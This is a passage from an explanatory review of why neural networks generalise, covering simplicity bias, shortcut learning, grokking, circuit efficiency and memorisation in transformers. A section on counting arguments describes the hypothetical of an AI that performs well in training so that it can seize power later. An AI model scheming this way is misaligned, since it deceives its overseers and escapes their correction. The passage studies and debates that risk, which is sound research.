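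*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) traced much of this agreement to how Chiang and colleagues initialised their networks. Large starting weights made the network's outputs so large that the loss became tiny as soon as the network classified every training example correctly. Gradient descent then nearly stopped, leaving some examples very close to the boundary between classes. On 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, the average test accuracies were as follows.

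| How the weights were found | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Random draws that fit the training images | 82.8 |
| Gradient descent, large starting weights | 83.6 |
| Gradient descent, standard starting weights | 96.3 |

Guessing would score about 50 per cent, so random draws achieve roughly 70 per cent of gradient descent's improvement over guessing. They also make over four times as many errors as gradient descent. When Peleg and Hein ran gradient descent on randomly drawn networks that already fitted the data, almost all of them improved.

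Making networks wider improved the results of gradient descent but left those of random draws about the same, so the benefit of width came from the optimiser. Making networks deeper worsened the results of random draws and either worsened those of gradient descent or left them unchanged, which suggests that the architecture was responsible. The experiments used very few training images, so the result on depth may not hold for ordinary datasets.

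*Neural Redshift* (2024) reports that Chiang and colleagues' result held under a different loss function but disappeared when the researchers replaced the network with one built to have no preference for simple functions. This is further evidence that the preference for simple functions does not come from the loss.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that whether randomly drawn networks generalise can depend on whether they are made wider or deeper. The networks reconstruct a table of numbers from a few measurements, which is possible because the table has a simple structure (low rank). As the network gets wider, random draws that fit the measurements become no better than draws that ignore them, because each entry of the table is then a sum of many independent random terms and knowing some entries doesn't help predict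 the rest. As a linear network gets deeper, random draws that fit the measurements approach perfect reconstruction, because a product of many random matrices is dominated by a few directions and so is close to low rank. Gradient descent does well in both cases.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a more general result in favour of the architecture. They consider a network of width W and depth D, with weights drawn uniformly from all those that fit the training data. If a smaller network of width w and depth d could explain the data, the chance of a wrong prediction on a new input is at most about

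w × d × W × D / n

for n examples, ignoring logarithms and constants. The reason is that a small network can sit inside a large one in a vast number of ways. Its w units per layer must ignore the other units, which fixes about w × W weights per layer, while the rest can take almost any value. With W = 1,000, D = 10 and w = 10, this fixes about 100,000 weights out of 10 million. Weights that fit the data but generalise badly are also plentiful, but each new example rules more of them out, and eventually the copies of the small network outnumber them.

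These two results are compatible, since Madhow and Wang's bound also becomes useless if the width grows while the number of examples stays fixed. If an adversary corrupts a fixed share of the labels, the bound on the error is roughly that share multiplied by the width, which guarantees little for a wide network. The theorem also concerns only outputs, so it does not establish that the drawn network contains the small one as a working part. Millions of the drawn network's weights may be random numbers with no effect.

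The evidence so far suggests that architecture and initialisation explain why many networks generalise, and that gradient descent often makes them generalise considerably better. Nobody knows how the two effects compare in large language models, because such a model can't be found by drawing weights at random.

### How the preference changes with more data

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, describes how a Bayesian learner trades fit against simplicity. A solution is simpler in this sense if its weights can vary more without raising the loss much. For a single weight w between −1 and 1, a loss of w² stays below 0.0001 only while w is within 0.01 of zero, which is 1 per cent of the range. If the loss is w⁴, w can be anywhere within 0.1 of zero, which is 10 per cent. The share of weights with loss below a small ε shrinks as ε^λ, where λ is 1/2 in the first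 case and 1/4 in the second. A solution with a smaller λ is more degenerate, meaning that more of its weights, or combinations of them, hardly affect the loss.

With n examples, a learner can detect differences in average loss of about 1/n. The share of weights that count as equally good is then about n^(−λ), and it takes λ log n nats to pick out that region. Adding the cost of the data gives the quantity that the learner approximately minimises:

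nL + λ log n

where L is the average loss per example. This is a two-part code like Alice's, with the model's cost now depending on how precisely she has to specify the weights. In the table below, a rough solution has L = 0.30 and λ = 10, and a detailed one has L = 0.25 and λ = 40.

| Examples | Rough solution | Detailed solution | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 + 69 = 369 | 250 + 276 = 526 | Rough |
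| 10,000 | 3,000 + 92 = 3,092 | 2,500 + 368 = 2,868 | Detailed |

The preference switches at about 5,100 examples. The benefit of a better fit grows in proportion to the number of examples, while the penalty for complexity grows only with its logarithm, so any real advantage in fit eventually outweighs the penalty. A similar trade-off appears in transformers trained on mixtures of tasks.

The formula holds for large n and for a learner that samples weights according to Bayes' rule, so whether it applies to gradient descent is disputed, as before. A low λ shows that many changes to the network's weights are harmless, but not that the network reuses one mechanism.

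### Shortcuts

A preference for simplicity does harm when the simplest rule that fits the training data is not the intended one. Researchers call this shortcut learning. For instance, a network trained on photographs of cows in fields may learn to detect grass rather than cows, and then miss a cow on a beach.

Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built images from two parts, a handwritten digit and a photograph of a vehicle. Images in one class showed a 0 and a car, and images in the other showed a 1 and a truck, so either part was enough to identify the class. The trained networks used only the digit. When the researchers scrambled the digits and left the vehicles unchanged, accuracy fell to about chance.

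Suppose the shortcut takes 20 bits to describe and the intended rule takes 50. If both fit all 1,000 training images, a learner that weights functions by 2^(−K) favours the shortcut by a factor of 2^30, or about a billion. Adding more images that fit both will not change that. But if some images contradict the shortcut, its description has to include them as exceptions, at about 10 bits each to identify the image. With more than three exceptions, the intended rule becomes the shorter description, so the variety of the data can matter more than the amount.

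### Counting arguments about scheming

The same mathematics bears on a dispute about AI safety. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith examines whether an AI system might perform well in training in order to gain power later. He considers an argument based on counting the goals that could lead a system to perform well. Many long-term goals would give it a reason to scheme in this way, whereas a system that performs well without scheming needs fairly specific goals. Most possible systems that do well in training would therefore be schemers, so training would probably produce one. Carlsmith puts more weight on a looser version, in which there are enough ways to end up with a schemer that we should take the possibility seriously unless something about training rules it out.

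Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), reply that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks always overfit, because far more functions fit the training data and fail on new data than fit both. In the Boolean task, counting functions gives odds of 220 billion to one against a good score, yet the ordered network still scores well on simple targets. They conclude that counting possible outcomes does not show what training will produce.

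In the discussion that followed, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic answered that we should count settings of the weights instead of functions or goals, because training searches over weights. Counting this way does not predict overfitting in the Boolean experiment, since simple functions take up so much of the space of weights. Counting therefore survives as a method, but the argument about scheming now needs the further premise that schemers take up more of this space than other systems that do equally well. The number of possible goals does not settle that, because each goal might take up very little space.

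Another weakness of the comparison with overfitting is that an overfitted network fails on held-out data, whereas a schemer would do well on held-out data that resembled its training data. Good test scores are therefore evidence against overfitting but not against scheming. Scheming is closer to shortcut learning in this respect, because both match the intended behaviour on familiar data and depart from it only in new situations.

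A bias towards simplicity could also favour either a schemer or a system with the goal its developers intended. A schemer might have a simpler goal, but it would also need machinery for working out when to behave as intended. Carlsmith doubts that a simpler goal would make the system much simpler, since a capable system already has the concepts needed to represent a more complicated goal. Nobody has measured how much of the space of weights either kind of system occupies, and Peleg and Hein's results suggest that volume alone would not determine which kind gradient descent finds.

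## Learning modular addition after memorising the answers

Gradient descent does not always keep the first solution that fits the data. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on small sets of calculations and kept training them long after they had fitted every example. At first, the networks did no better than chance on calculations left out of training, but much later some reached perfect accuracy. The researchers called this delayed jump grokking, and found that the less data a network had, the more training it needed to reach it. The delayed success of Sheppard and colleagues' transformer on division modulo 97 was an example.

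Grokking lets researchers watch a single network go from memorising answers to applying a rule. For modular addition, they also know in detail how the network carries it out.

### Adding numbers by adding angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the algorithm that small transformers use after grokking modular addition. It places the numbers around a circle and adds them by rotation. For a modulus p and a whole number k, called a frequency, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 360° × k/p. To add a and b, the network does the following:

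1. The input layer converts a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b.
2. The middle layers combine these using two standard identities:
   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. The output layer gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc), which equals cos(w(a+b−c)).
4. The network adds up these scores over several frequencies and picks the candidate with the highest total.

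For example, 5 + 4 modulo 7 is 2. At frequency 1, each increase of 1 is a turn of about 51.4°, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. Their cosines are −0.22 and −0.90, and their sines are −0.97 and −0.43. The angle-addition identities give a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of 0.97 for the sum, which puts it at 102.9°, the angle for 2. The network never has to subtract 7, because a full turn leads back to the same point.

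| Candidate answer | Score at frequency 1 | Score at frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | −0.28 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | −0.22 | −1.12 |

Frequency 1 alone picks the right answer, but its lead over the next candidate is only 0.38. The second frequency raises the lead to 1.60. Extra frequencies matter more for larger moduli. With modulus 113, a common choice in these experiments, any single frequency leaves some wrong answer scoring within 0.002 of the right one.

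The network uses one mechanism, the same set of rotations, to answer all 12,769 questions modulo 113. Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, so they could measure how strongly it was present earlier in training. They divided training into memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup, when the network loses its memorised answers. The algorithm grew gradually while test accuracy was still poor, so the weights had been changing slowly before accuracy suddenly jumped.

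According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), grokking is the setting where researchers have demonstrated such measures most completely. Researchers usually derive the measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training, which makes them hard to use for forecasting a rule that nobody has yet found in a network.

### Why weight decay can favour the rule

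A circuit is the part of a network that carries out a particular computation. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, propose that a memorising circuit and a general circuit can exist side by side and contribute to the same output scores. Training with weight decay lowers the sum

prediction loss + (α/2) × (norm of the weights)²

where α sets the strength of the weight decay. The prediction loss continues to fall as the scores grow, even when every training answer is already right. With 113 possible answers, the loss is about 0.005 if the right answer leads all the others by 10, and about 0.0007 if it leads by 12. But larger scores require larger weights, which increase the second term. Training therefore tends to strengthen whichever circuit gives larger scores for the same norm. Varma and colleagues call that circuit more efficient.

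Efficiency depends on the amount of data. A memorising circuit has to store something new for nearly every added example, while a general circuit already gives the right answer. Suppose that a lead of 10 requires a squared norm of 1,000 from the general circuit, and 0.5 per training example from the memorising one. The two are equally efficient at 2,000 examples, which is the critical dataset size. With 5,000 examples the memorising circuit needs 2,500, so weight decay favours the rule. With 1,000 examples it needs only 500, so weight decay favours the table. (These numbers are invented, and the real relationship need not be a straight line.)

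The delay also requires the general circuit to form more slowly than the memorising one. Varma and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation in which both circuits were fixed tables and training changed only their strengths. Test loss fell after a delay when the general circuit was slower but more efficient, immediately when both circuits were equally fast, and never when the general circuit was less efficient. Accuracy can jump even though the strengths change smoothly, because the network's answer switches as soon as a different candidate scores highest.

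### Losing the rule again

Varma and colleagues confirmed four predictions, mainly using one-layer transformers and addition modulo 113. To test the first, which concerned efficiency, they trained some networks on random labels, which could only be memorised, and compared them with networks that relied almost entirely on the trigonometric algorithm. To produce scores of a given size, the memorising networks needed a larger norm as the training set grew, while the general networks needed the same norm at every size. The results varied considerably with the random starting weights, and the most efficient memorising networks were more efficient than the general ones.

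The researchers also tested two further predictions. They took networks that had learned the rule from the full set of sums and continued training them on a small subset. They expected the networks to lose the rule, which they call ungrokking, if the subset was below the critical size, because the memorising circuit is more efficient there. Test accuracy did fall from 100 per cent to nearly zero, while training accuracy remained perfect. As they also predicted, the size at which this happened did not depend on the strength of the weight decay, because the strength does not affect which circuit is more efficient. They found the same pattern in most of the other arithmetic tasks they tried.

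Ungrokking is some evidence against the idea that training tends towards compact internal models. These networks had already learned a rule that worked for every question, and further training on correct answers replaced it with a lookup table.

The fourth prediction was semi-grokking, a delayed rise to middling accuracy when the two circuits are about equally efficient. The theory allowed this but did not require it. Of 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training examples, at least six clearly ended this way, and the example the researchers highlight reached 83 per cent accuracy. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully, and the researchers suspect that many of the runs that ended there would also have generalised fully with longer training.

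The theory fitted other results less well. If there were a single critical size, a network should reach the same accuracy at that size whichever solution it started from. But one network that started from random weights reached about 70 per cent with roughly 2,000 examples, while networks that started with the rule fell to that level at 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical size is an oversimplification, since the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits form. Their theory also doesn't explain why the general circuit forms slowly or, its largest gap, why grokking sometimes occurs without weight decay.

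### Whether falling weights cause the jump

If the theory is right, stopping the weights from shrinking should prevent grokking. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* by removing weight decay, or holding the weights' norm fixed, as soon as a network had memorised its training data. None of the six altered runs generalised, while all three ordinary runs did.

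They also derived a formula for the delay. At each step, weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate (the step size) and λ is the decay strength. The squared norm V therefore shrinks by a fraction of about 2ηλ per step if nothing opposes it. The time it takes to fall from its value at memorisation to the value at which the network generalises is

delay ≈ ln(V at memorisation / V at generalisation) / (2κηλ)

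The factor κ corrects for the optimiser's other updates, which slow the shrinkage. It was about 0.24 for one-layer transformers. With η = 0.001, λ = 1 and a tenfold fall in V, the delay is about 4,800 steps. The researchers set the constants from one configuration and then predicted the delays of 26 other runs with an average error of 17.7 per cent, although the longest delay was 41 times the shortest.

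The weights had to change direction as well as shrink. They turned by about 47° in the main experiment but only about 12° in the altered runs. This makes sense because multiplying all the weights by the same number would leave most networks' answers unchanged.

In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria fitted a different formula to 384 configurations of small networks. Doubling the data shortened the time to generalisation by a factor of about 4, while doubling the width shortened it by a factor of only about 1.2. Doubling the weight decay shortened it by a factor of about 1.6, whereas the formula of Truong and colleagues implies a factor of 2. The exact law is therefore unsettled, but weight decay is an important influence in both results.

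Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent*, prove a compatible result for a broad class of networks. Delayed generalisation can occur when training error becomes small before weight decay has smoothed the network's predictions between training examples, provided training then stays near a good fit for long enough. The proof uses squared error, not the cross-entropy loss used in most grokking experiments.

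### Other explanations for the delay

Grokking may have more than one cause. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) emphasise the size of the starting weights. When they plotted loss against the norm of the weights, training loss typically formed an L, staying low at all large norms, while test loss formed a U, with its minimum in a middle range. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its data quickly but generalises only after its norm has fallen into that range. They used this idea to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on algorithmic data. Their account explains better than circuit efficiency does why ordinary tasks rarely show a delay at standard starting weights.

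However, the norm doesn't always have to fall. *A Survey on Grokking* (Bertolotti and Cazzola, 2026) cites experiments by Golechha in which networks grokked even with a penalty that pushed their weights to grow.

Tanishq Kumar and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2024, that the delay comes from a change in how the network learns. A network whose weights have moved only slightly behaves like a linear model with fixed features, because its internal responses to the inputs have barely changed. It may be able to memorise the training data in this state and learn features suited to the task only later. This explanation has the advantage of accounting for why the general circuit forms slowly, which Varma and colleagues take as given.

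Without weight decay, sudden instabilities may have a similar effect. Bertolotti and Cazzola describe work by Thilak and colleagues on "slingshots", in which the last layer's weights grow rapidly, the loss spikes, and the network moves to a different region of weight space. Test accuracy often improves at the same time. In those experiments, networks without slingshots did not grok. But slingshots disappeared when the researchers added weight decay, and most of the networks Varma and colleagues studied grokked without them. Slingshots are therefore a better explanation for some runs without weight decay than for grokking in general.

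Numerical rounding may explain why other runs without weight decay never generalise. In these runs, nothing stops the scores from growing. If a wrong answer scores 17 below the right one, it contributes e^(−17), or about 0.00000004, to the sum used to compute the loss, while the right answer contributes 1. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds the total to exactly 1. Once this happens for all the wrong answers, the computed loss is zero and training can stall, even though the true loss is slightly above zero.

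Delayed generalisation also occurs outside neural networks. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression and Gaussian processes, and induced it on algorithmic data by adding irrelevant inputs. They suggest that it may occur in any model whose search for a solution depends on both error and complexity. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* reports that penalties favouring fewer connections or a simpler internal structure also affect grokking, so the pressure towards simplicity need not come from weight decay.

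The circuit efficiency explanation has the best record of predicting new behaviour, but only for networks trained with weight decay. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself has a weaker bias towards efficient circuits, which adds to the effect of weight decay. This would explain why networks can grok without weight decay, but more slowly.

### Complexity during training

A small norm does not guarantee a short description, so a fall in the norm doesn't establish that the network has become simpler. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues estimated the description length more directly. They rounded a network's weights and replaced its weight matrices with simpler approximations, going as far as they could while changing the training loss only slightly. They then compressed the result with gzip, a standard file-compression program. The size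 of the compressed file is an upper bound on the information the network needs for its performance.

This bound rose as the networks memorised and fell as they generalised. Networks trained without regularisation never generalised, and their bound rose and stayed high. Simplifying the weights before compressing them was essential, because compressing the original weights gave files more than ten times as large, whose size hardly changed during training. Most of the content of those files was random detail left over from the starting weights.

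In Alice's two-part code, describing the model takes fewer bits if it uses the rule than if it stores the memorised answers. The loss does not measure the length of that description, and in these experiments networks achieved the saving only with regularisation.

### One algorithm in circuits of different sizes

Even when a network learns the rule, the loss and the data do not determine how it spreads the computation over its neurons (its individual units). In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons on addition modulo 31, using 60 per cent of the 961 possible questions. Their standard optimiser was Adam, which scales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradient.

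One set of runs differed only in the strength of weight decay. At each of four strengths from 0.0001 to 0.003, all five runs generalised. Without weight decay, none of the five runs generalised within 15,000 epochs, and at 0.01 the networks could not fit the training data. Networks trained with another optimiser, Nero, generalised without weight decay, but Nero also restrains the weights, by fixing the norm of each neuron's incoming weights.

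Learning the rule also depended on the gradient information the optimiser received. When Sager and colleagues passed on only the sign of each gradient, or sent errors backwards through fixed random connections, the networks fitted the training data but had nearly zero test accuracy after 15,000 epochs. These runs used the same weight decay as the standard ones, so weight decay alone did not guarantee that a network would learn the rule.

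The main experiment changed how the learning signal was shared among neurons. The signal for a neuron is the gradient of its incoming weights, and its size normally varies greatly from neuron to neuron. The researchers made the signals in the first hidden layer equal in size, without changing their directions, before passing them to Adam. They measured how evenly the trained networks used their neurons by calculating an effective number of neurons from the length of each neuron's vector of outgoing weights. This number is the square of the sum of the lengths, divided by the sum of their squares. For example, two neurons with lengths 3 and 1 count as 16/10 = 1.6 neurons.

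Networks trained the standard way had about 154 effective neurons, and 84 of their 256 neurons were almost unused. Training with equal signals raised the effective number to 254. Both kinds of network passed tests for the same trigonometric algorithm. When the researchers fitted a trigonometric formula to each network's scores, the formula alone gave the correct answer to every held-out question. But it accounted for only 57 per cent of the variation in the standard network's scores and 42 per cent in the other's, so the networks also computed much that the idealised algorithm leaves out.

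| Measurement | Standard signals | Equal signals | New network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective neurons out of 256 | 154 | 254 | – |
| Test accuracy | 0.998 | 0.976 | – |
| Neurons removed before accuracy falls below half, most damaging first | 23 | 61 | – |
| Share of neurons removable with accuracy above 0.9, smallest outgoing weights first | 62% | 20% | – |
| Epochs to learn subtraction | 640 | 1,540 | 1,410 |
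| Epochs to learn multiplication | 1,800 | 1,940 | 1,200 |

The spread-out network was more robust to damage, including the removal of random neurons, while the concentrated one was easier to prune. The concentrated network also learned subtraction more than twice as fast, mainly because it could use its spare neurons. When the researchers removed those neurons before training it on subtraction, it lost about two-thirds of its advantage. Neither network had an advantage in learning multiplication, which does not use the same frequencies as addition.

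The spread-out network's lower test accuracy is avoidable. With 2,048 neurons per layer, both versions scored 0.998, although the spread-out one used 2,046 effective neurons and the other used 332.

The difference in circuit size came from the balance between the learning signal and weight decay. Adam gives even a neuron with a weak signal a full-sized step, but that step consists mostly of weight decay, so the neuron's weights shrink towards zero. Adjusting only the decay for each neuron also spread the computation over almost the whole layer, while adjusting the decay and the gradients by the same factor left it concentrated.

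Finding a small circuit is therefore not good evidence that the task, or pressure to predict well, required one. Such differences in organisation would hardly show up in test accuracy, and neither would the fractured representations that Kumar, Clune and colleagues describe.

### A rule underneath memorised errors

A network can also learn the rule even when its outputs don't follow it. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113 with up to 80 per cent of the training labels corrupted. They then split each neuron's weights into waves of different frequencies and kept only the strongest. Even with 80 per cent of the labels corrupted, the filtered network had nearly perfect test accuracy, while the discarded frequencies mostly reproduced the wrong labels.

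As with Ketha and Ramaswamy's mislabelled digits, the correct labels (20 per cent of the total) still far outnumbered the labels that were wrong by any given amount (about 0.7 per cent for each amount).

The filter keeps exactly the kind of wave that the trigonometric algorithm needs, but these waves add numbers only if their starting points, or phases, are correctly aligned. The networks learned this alignment in training, so the filter does not supply the rule. In networks trained on addition, the phases of the two inputs added up to that of the output, and in networks trained on subtraction, their difference matched it. However, the filter works only because researchers know what to look for. When Liu and Lu instead tried to separate the rule from the errors by selecting whole neurons, accuracy improved much less, so the two are mixed across the same neurons.

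This is a stronger case of coexistence than the image networks of Ketha and Ramaswamy, because here the hidden structure is a complete rule. Networks often learn patterns before noise, as Arpit and colleagues found, but these networks began fitting wrong labels slightly sooner than right ones. Liu and Lu saw the same order early in training on handwritten digits when each update used the whole training set. They suggest that wrongly labelled examples can produce a larger learning signal at the start.

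### Evidence from language models

The evidence for grokking in language-model pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, is mostly indirect. Large models are trained on much of their text only once, so their loss on each new batch is close to their loss on test data. A model trained this way cannot have a long period of perfect training performance and poor test performance on its data as a whole. Something similar could still happen with particular skills or frequently repeated passages.

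Varma and colleagues expect efficiency to matter in realistic models too, but with less dramatic effects. The sharp jump in modular addition depends on having only two groups of circuits, with nothing in between. Predicting text requires many circuits, for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and so on, and these probably differ widely in how efficient they are and how quickly they are learned. Many small transitions at different times could add up to a smooth loss curve.

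Varma and colleagues point to work by Olsson and colleagues, who found that the formation of induction heads coincides with a sudden change during language-model training. Induction heads are circuits that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and predict that the same continuation will follow. But a sudden gain in ability is grokking only if it comes after the model has fitted the relevant training data. A result by Singh and colleagues is closer to the theory. They found that transformers without weight decay later replaced this use of context with information stored in their weights, while the use of context remained strong in those with weight decay. Varma and colleagues suggest that circuit efficiency also explains this, though they did not test it.

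Sager and colleagues found that the balance between learning signal and weight decay also affects a language model with 30 million parameters. Adjusting the decay for each unit cut the share of nearly unused units from 24 to 1.3 per cent and slightly improved predictions on held-out text. The experiment did not test for delayed generalisation. Qiu and colleagues found that repeating text does not reliably produce a compact solution. Transformers trained on mixtures of tasks can learn in the opposite order, generalising first and memorising later.

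## Transformers that learn the general rule first and memorise later

A network that groks memorises its training data first and finds the general rule later. Transformers trained on a mixture of related tasks can instead learn the rule first, and their training loss keeps falling as memorisation replaces it. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, propose a formula for when this happens.

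### Known urns and unknown urns

The simplest of their tasks uses urns of coloured balls. The researchers create D urns, each with a random mix of colours, and keep them fixed. To make a training sequence, they pick an urn at random and draw balls from it, putting each one back. The transformer sees the draws so far and predicts the next colour, but it isn't told which urn the balls come from. Memorising sequences would help little because each one is freshly drawn, but the transformer can memorise the urns, which recur throughout training.

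Wurgaft and colleagues compare the transformer with two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor knows the D urns exactly and assumes that the balls come from one of them. It weights each urn by the probability that the urn would produce the draws so far, then averages their mixes. The generalising predictor allows for any urn. If there are m colours, and n of the t balls drawn so far were red, it gives the next ball a probability of

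(n + 1) / (t + m)

of being red. This is the best possible rule if every mix of colours is equally likely in advance.

Suppose three urns hold balls that are 20, 50 and 80 per cent red and otherwise blue, and the first five draws from one of them are all red. The probabilities of this run are 0.0003, 0.031 and 0.328 respectively. The memorising predictor weights the urns in proportion to these probabilities, at 0.1, 8.7 and 91.2 per cent, and so predicts a 77 per cent chance of another red. The generalising predictor gives 6/7, or 86 per cent.

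| Draws so far | Memorising predictor: chance of red | Generalising predictor: chance of red |
|---|---|---|
| 5 red, 0 blue | 77% | 86% |
| 19 red, 1 blue | 80% | 91% |
| 95 red, 5 blue | 80% | 94% |

The memorising predictor is closer to the truth in every row if the balls come from the third urn. But if they come from a new urn that is 95 per cent red, its prediction stays at 80 per cent however many balls are drawn.

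All the training sequences come from known urns, so the memorising predictor has the lowest possible training loss. A transformer that behaves like the generalising predictor has therefore not minimised its loss.

In *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, Cagnetta and Christensen (2026) object to the word "memorising" because this predictor stores the urns, not the training sequences, and works on new sequences from those urns. The word fits if we treat each urn as a training example, since storing the training urns doesn't help the predictor with sequences from a new urn.

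### Two findings to explain

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied the number of tasks, each defined by a hidden list of eight coefficients. The transformer saw up to 16 inputs with noisy outputs and had to predict the output for each input from the examples before it. The generalising predictor in this setting is ridge regression, a standard method of estimating coefficients that favours small ones.

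With up to about 64 tasks, the transformers matched the memorising predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression. More training sequences per task made the transformer more like the memorising predictor below a task-diversity threshold of between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and more like ridge regression above it. Weight decay lowered the threshold, while making a small transformer larger raised it.

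The other finding is that a transformer trained without weight decay can lose the general rule, which Varma and colleagues linked to circuit efficiency. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on sequences of eight labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by an unlabelled one. The unlabelled character always appeared among the eight, and each character kept its label throughout training, so the transformer could either copy the label from the context or recall it from its weights. To test for copying, they gave the characters new labels at random.

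Copying emerged and then faded in runs of up to 50 million steps, while the training loss kept falling. Wurgaft and colleagues call this transient generalisation. An earlier experiment with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 steps, before copying reached its peak. Training on more characters slowed the decline in copying.

This is surprising because copying was enough to label every training image correctly. Singh and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a transformer can never make a perfectly sharp match between an image and its context, so stored labels allow a slightly lower loss.

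### A growing gain against a fixed cost

Wurgaft and colleagues treat training as a Bayesian choice between the two predictors, where the prior depends on each predictor's complexity and the likelihood depends on how well it fits the data.

The prior is 2^(−K^β), where K is the predictor's Kolmogorov complexity in bits and β sets how heavily the transformer penalises complexity. The likelihood is e^(−N′L), where L is the predictor's average loss on the training sequences and N′ is the effective amount of training. N′ grows more slowly than the number of training steps, N, because networks gain less from each step as training goes on. After N steps, the gap between their loss and its floor is typically proportional to 1/N^α. Summing this gap over all the steps gives a total proportional to N^(1−α), so N′ = γN^(1−α) for some constant γ.

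Taking logarithms and subtracting one predictor from the other gives

log-odds of memorising = γN^(1−α)ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)^β

The symbols have the following meanings:

- N is the number of training steps and D is the number of tasks.
- ΔL(D) is the generalising predictor's average training loss minus the memorising predictor's. It shrinks as D grows, because with many urns there is usually a known one close to any new mix.
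- α measures how quickly the returns to training diminish, and γ sets the overall scale.
- ΔK(D)^β is shorthand for ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β), where K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors. It grows with D, because the memorising predictor has to store every urn, while the general rule stays the same length.

The transformer's prediction should then be a weighted average of the two predictors, with weight 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)) on memorising. If α were 0 and β and γ were 1, the formula would give more weight to whichever predictor has the shorter two-part code, as in Alice's message to Bob.

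For example, let α = 0.5, γ = 1 and ΔL = 0.05, with a complexity cost of 10. (These numbers are invented.)

| Training steps | Gain in fit | Log-odds of memorising | Weight on memorising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | −5 | 0.7% |
| 40,000 | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| 90,000 | 15 | 5 | 99.3% |

Setting the log-odds to zero gives the time at which memorising overtakes the general rule:

N* = (ΔK(D)^β / γΔL(D))^(1/(1−α))

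With α = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so doubling the complexity cost to 20 quadruples the time, from 40,000 steps to 160,000. Halving ΔL has the same effect. Adding tasks raises the complexity cost and shrinks ΔL, so the delay can grow faster than the number of tasks. With enough tasks, the delay is longer than any practical training run, so the general rule appears permanent.

The formula explains both earlier findings. In this explanation, the loss always favours memorising, and the transformer learns the general rule first only because it is biased towards simplicity. Wurgaft and colleagues assume this bias rather than derive it.

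### How well the formula fits

The researchers trained transformers on 4 to 4,096 tasks in 72 configurations, covering urns, linear regression and a classification task similar to that of Singh and colleagues. They fitted only three numbers, α, β and γ, for each configuration and held back a fifth of the combinations of N and D for testing. The formula explained 97 per cent of the variation in the transformers' predictions on linear regression. Average agreement was 0.92 on classification, and the average rank correlation was 0.97 on urns.

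These averages include many combinations where one predictor alone describes the transformer well, so the time of the switch is a harder test. With urns, the delay grew faster than the number of tasks, as predicted. Wurgaft and colleagues measured the delay for up to 512 urns, which took 10 million training steps. The last two switches came later than the formula predicted.

When the optimiser used a constant step size, some transformers stopped moving towards the memorising predictor before they matched it. Gradually reducing the step size helped, but in linear regression this worked with 500 warm-up steps at the start of training and failed with 5,000.

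Wider networks memorised more, and the fitted β fell as width increased, so wider networks seem to penalise complexity less. A small drop in β can make memorisation overtake the general rule much sooner. If the memorising predictor takes 8,000 bits and the general rule 2,000, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 cuts the memorising predictor's extra complexity penalty from 31 to about 11. With α = 0.5 and everything else equal, it then overtakes the general rule in about an eighth of the time.

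The complexity estimates are the weakest part of the account. Wurgaft and colleagues wrote each predictor as a Python program, added any stored data, such as the table of urns, compressed the result with four standard file compressors, and used the size of the smallest file as K. But a procedure that is short in Python may be hard for a transformer to carry out, and vice versa. In three classification configurations with few tasks, the estimates gave the two predictors nearly equal complexity, although the transformers clearly tended to memorise. They fixed this by multiplying the size of the general rule's code by five.

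The formula also assumes only two candidates, which is untrue very early in training and in some slightly richer setups. All the setups are artificial, with a known number of equally common tasks and a known best rule. Nobody knows how to divide a language model's training text into such tasks, so D has no obvious value for that text.

### Measuring complexity in the network

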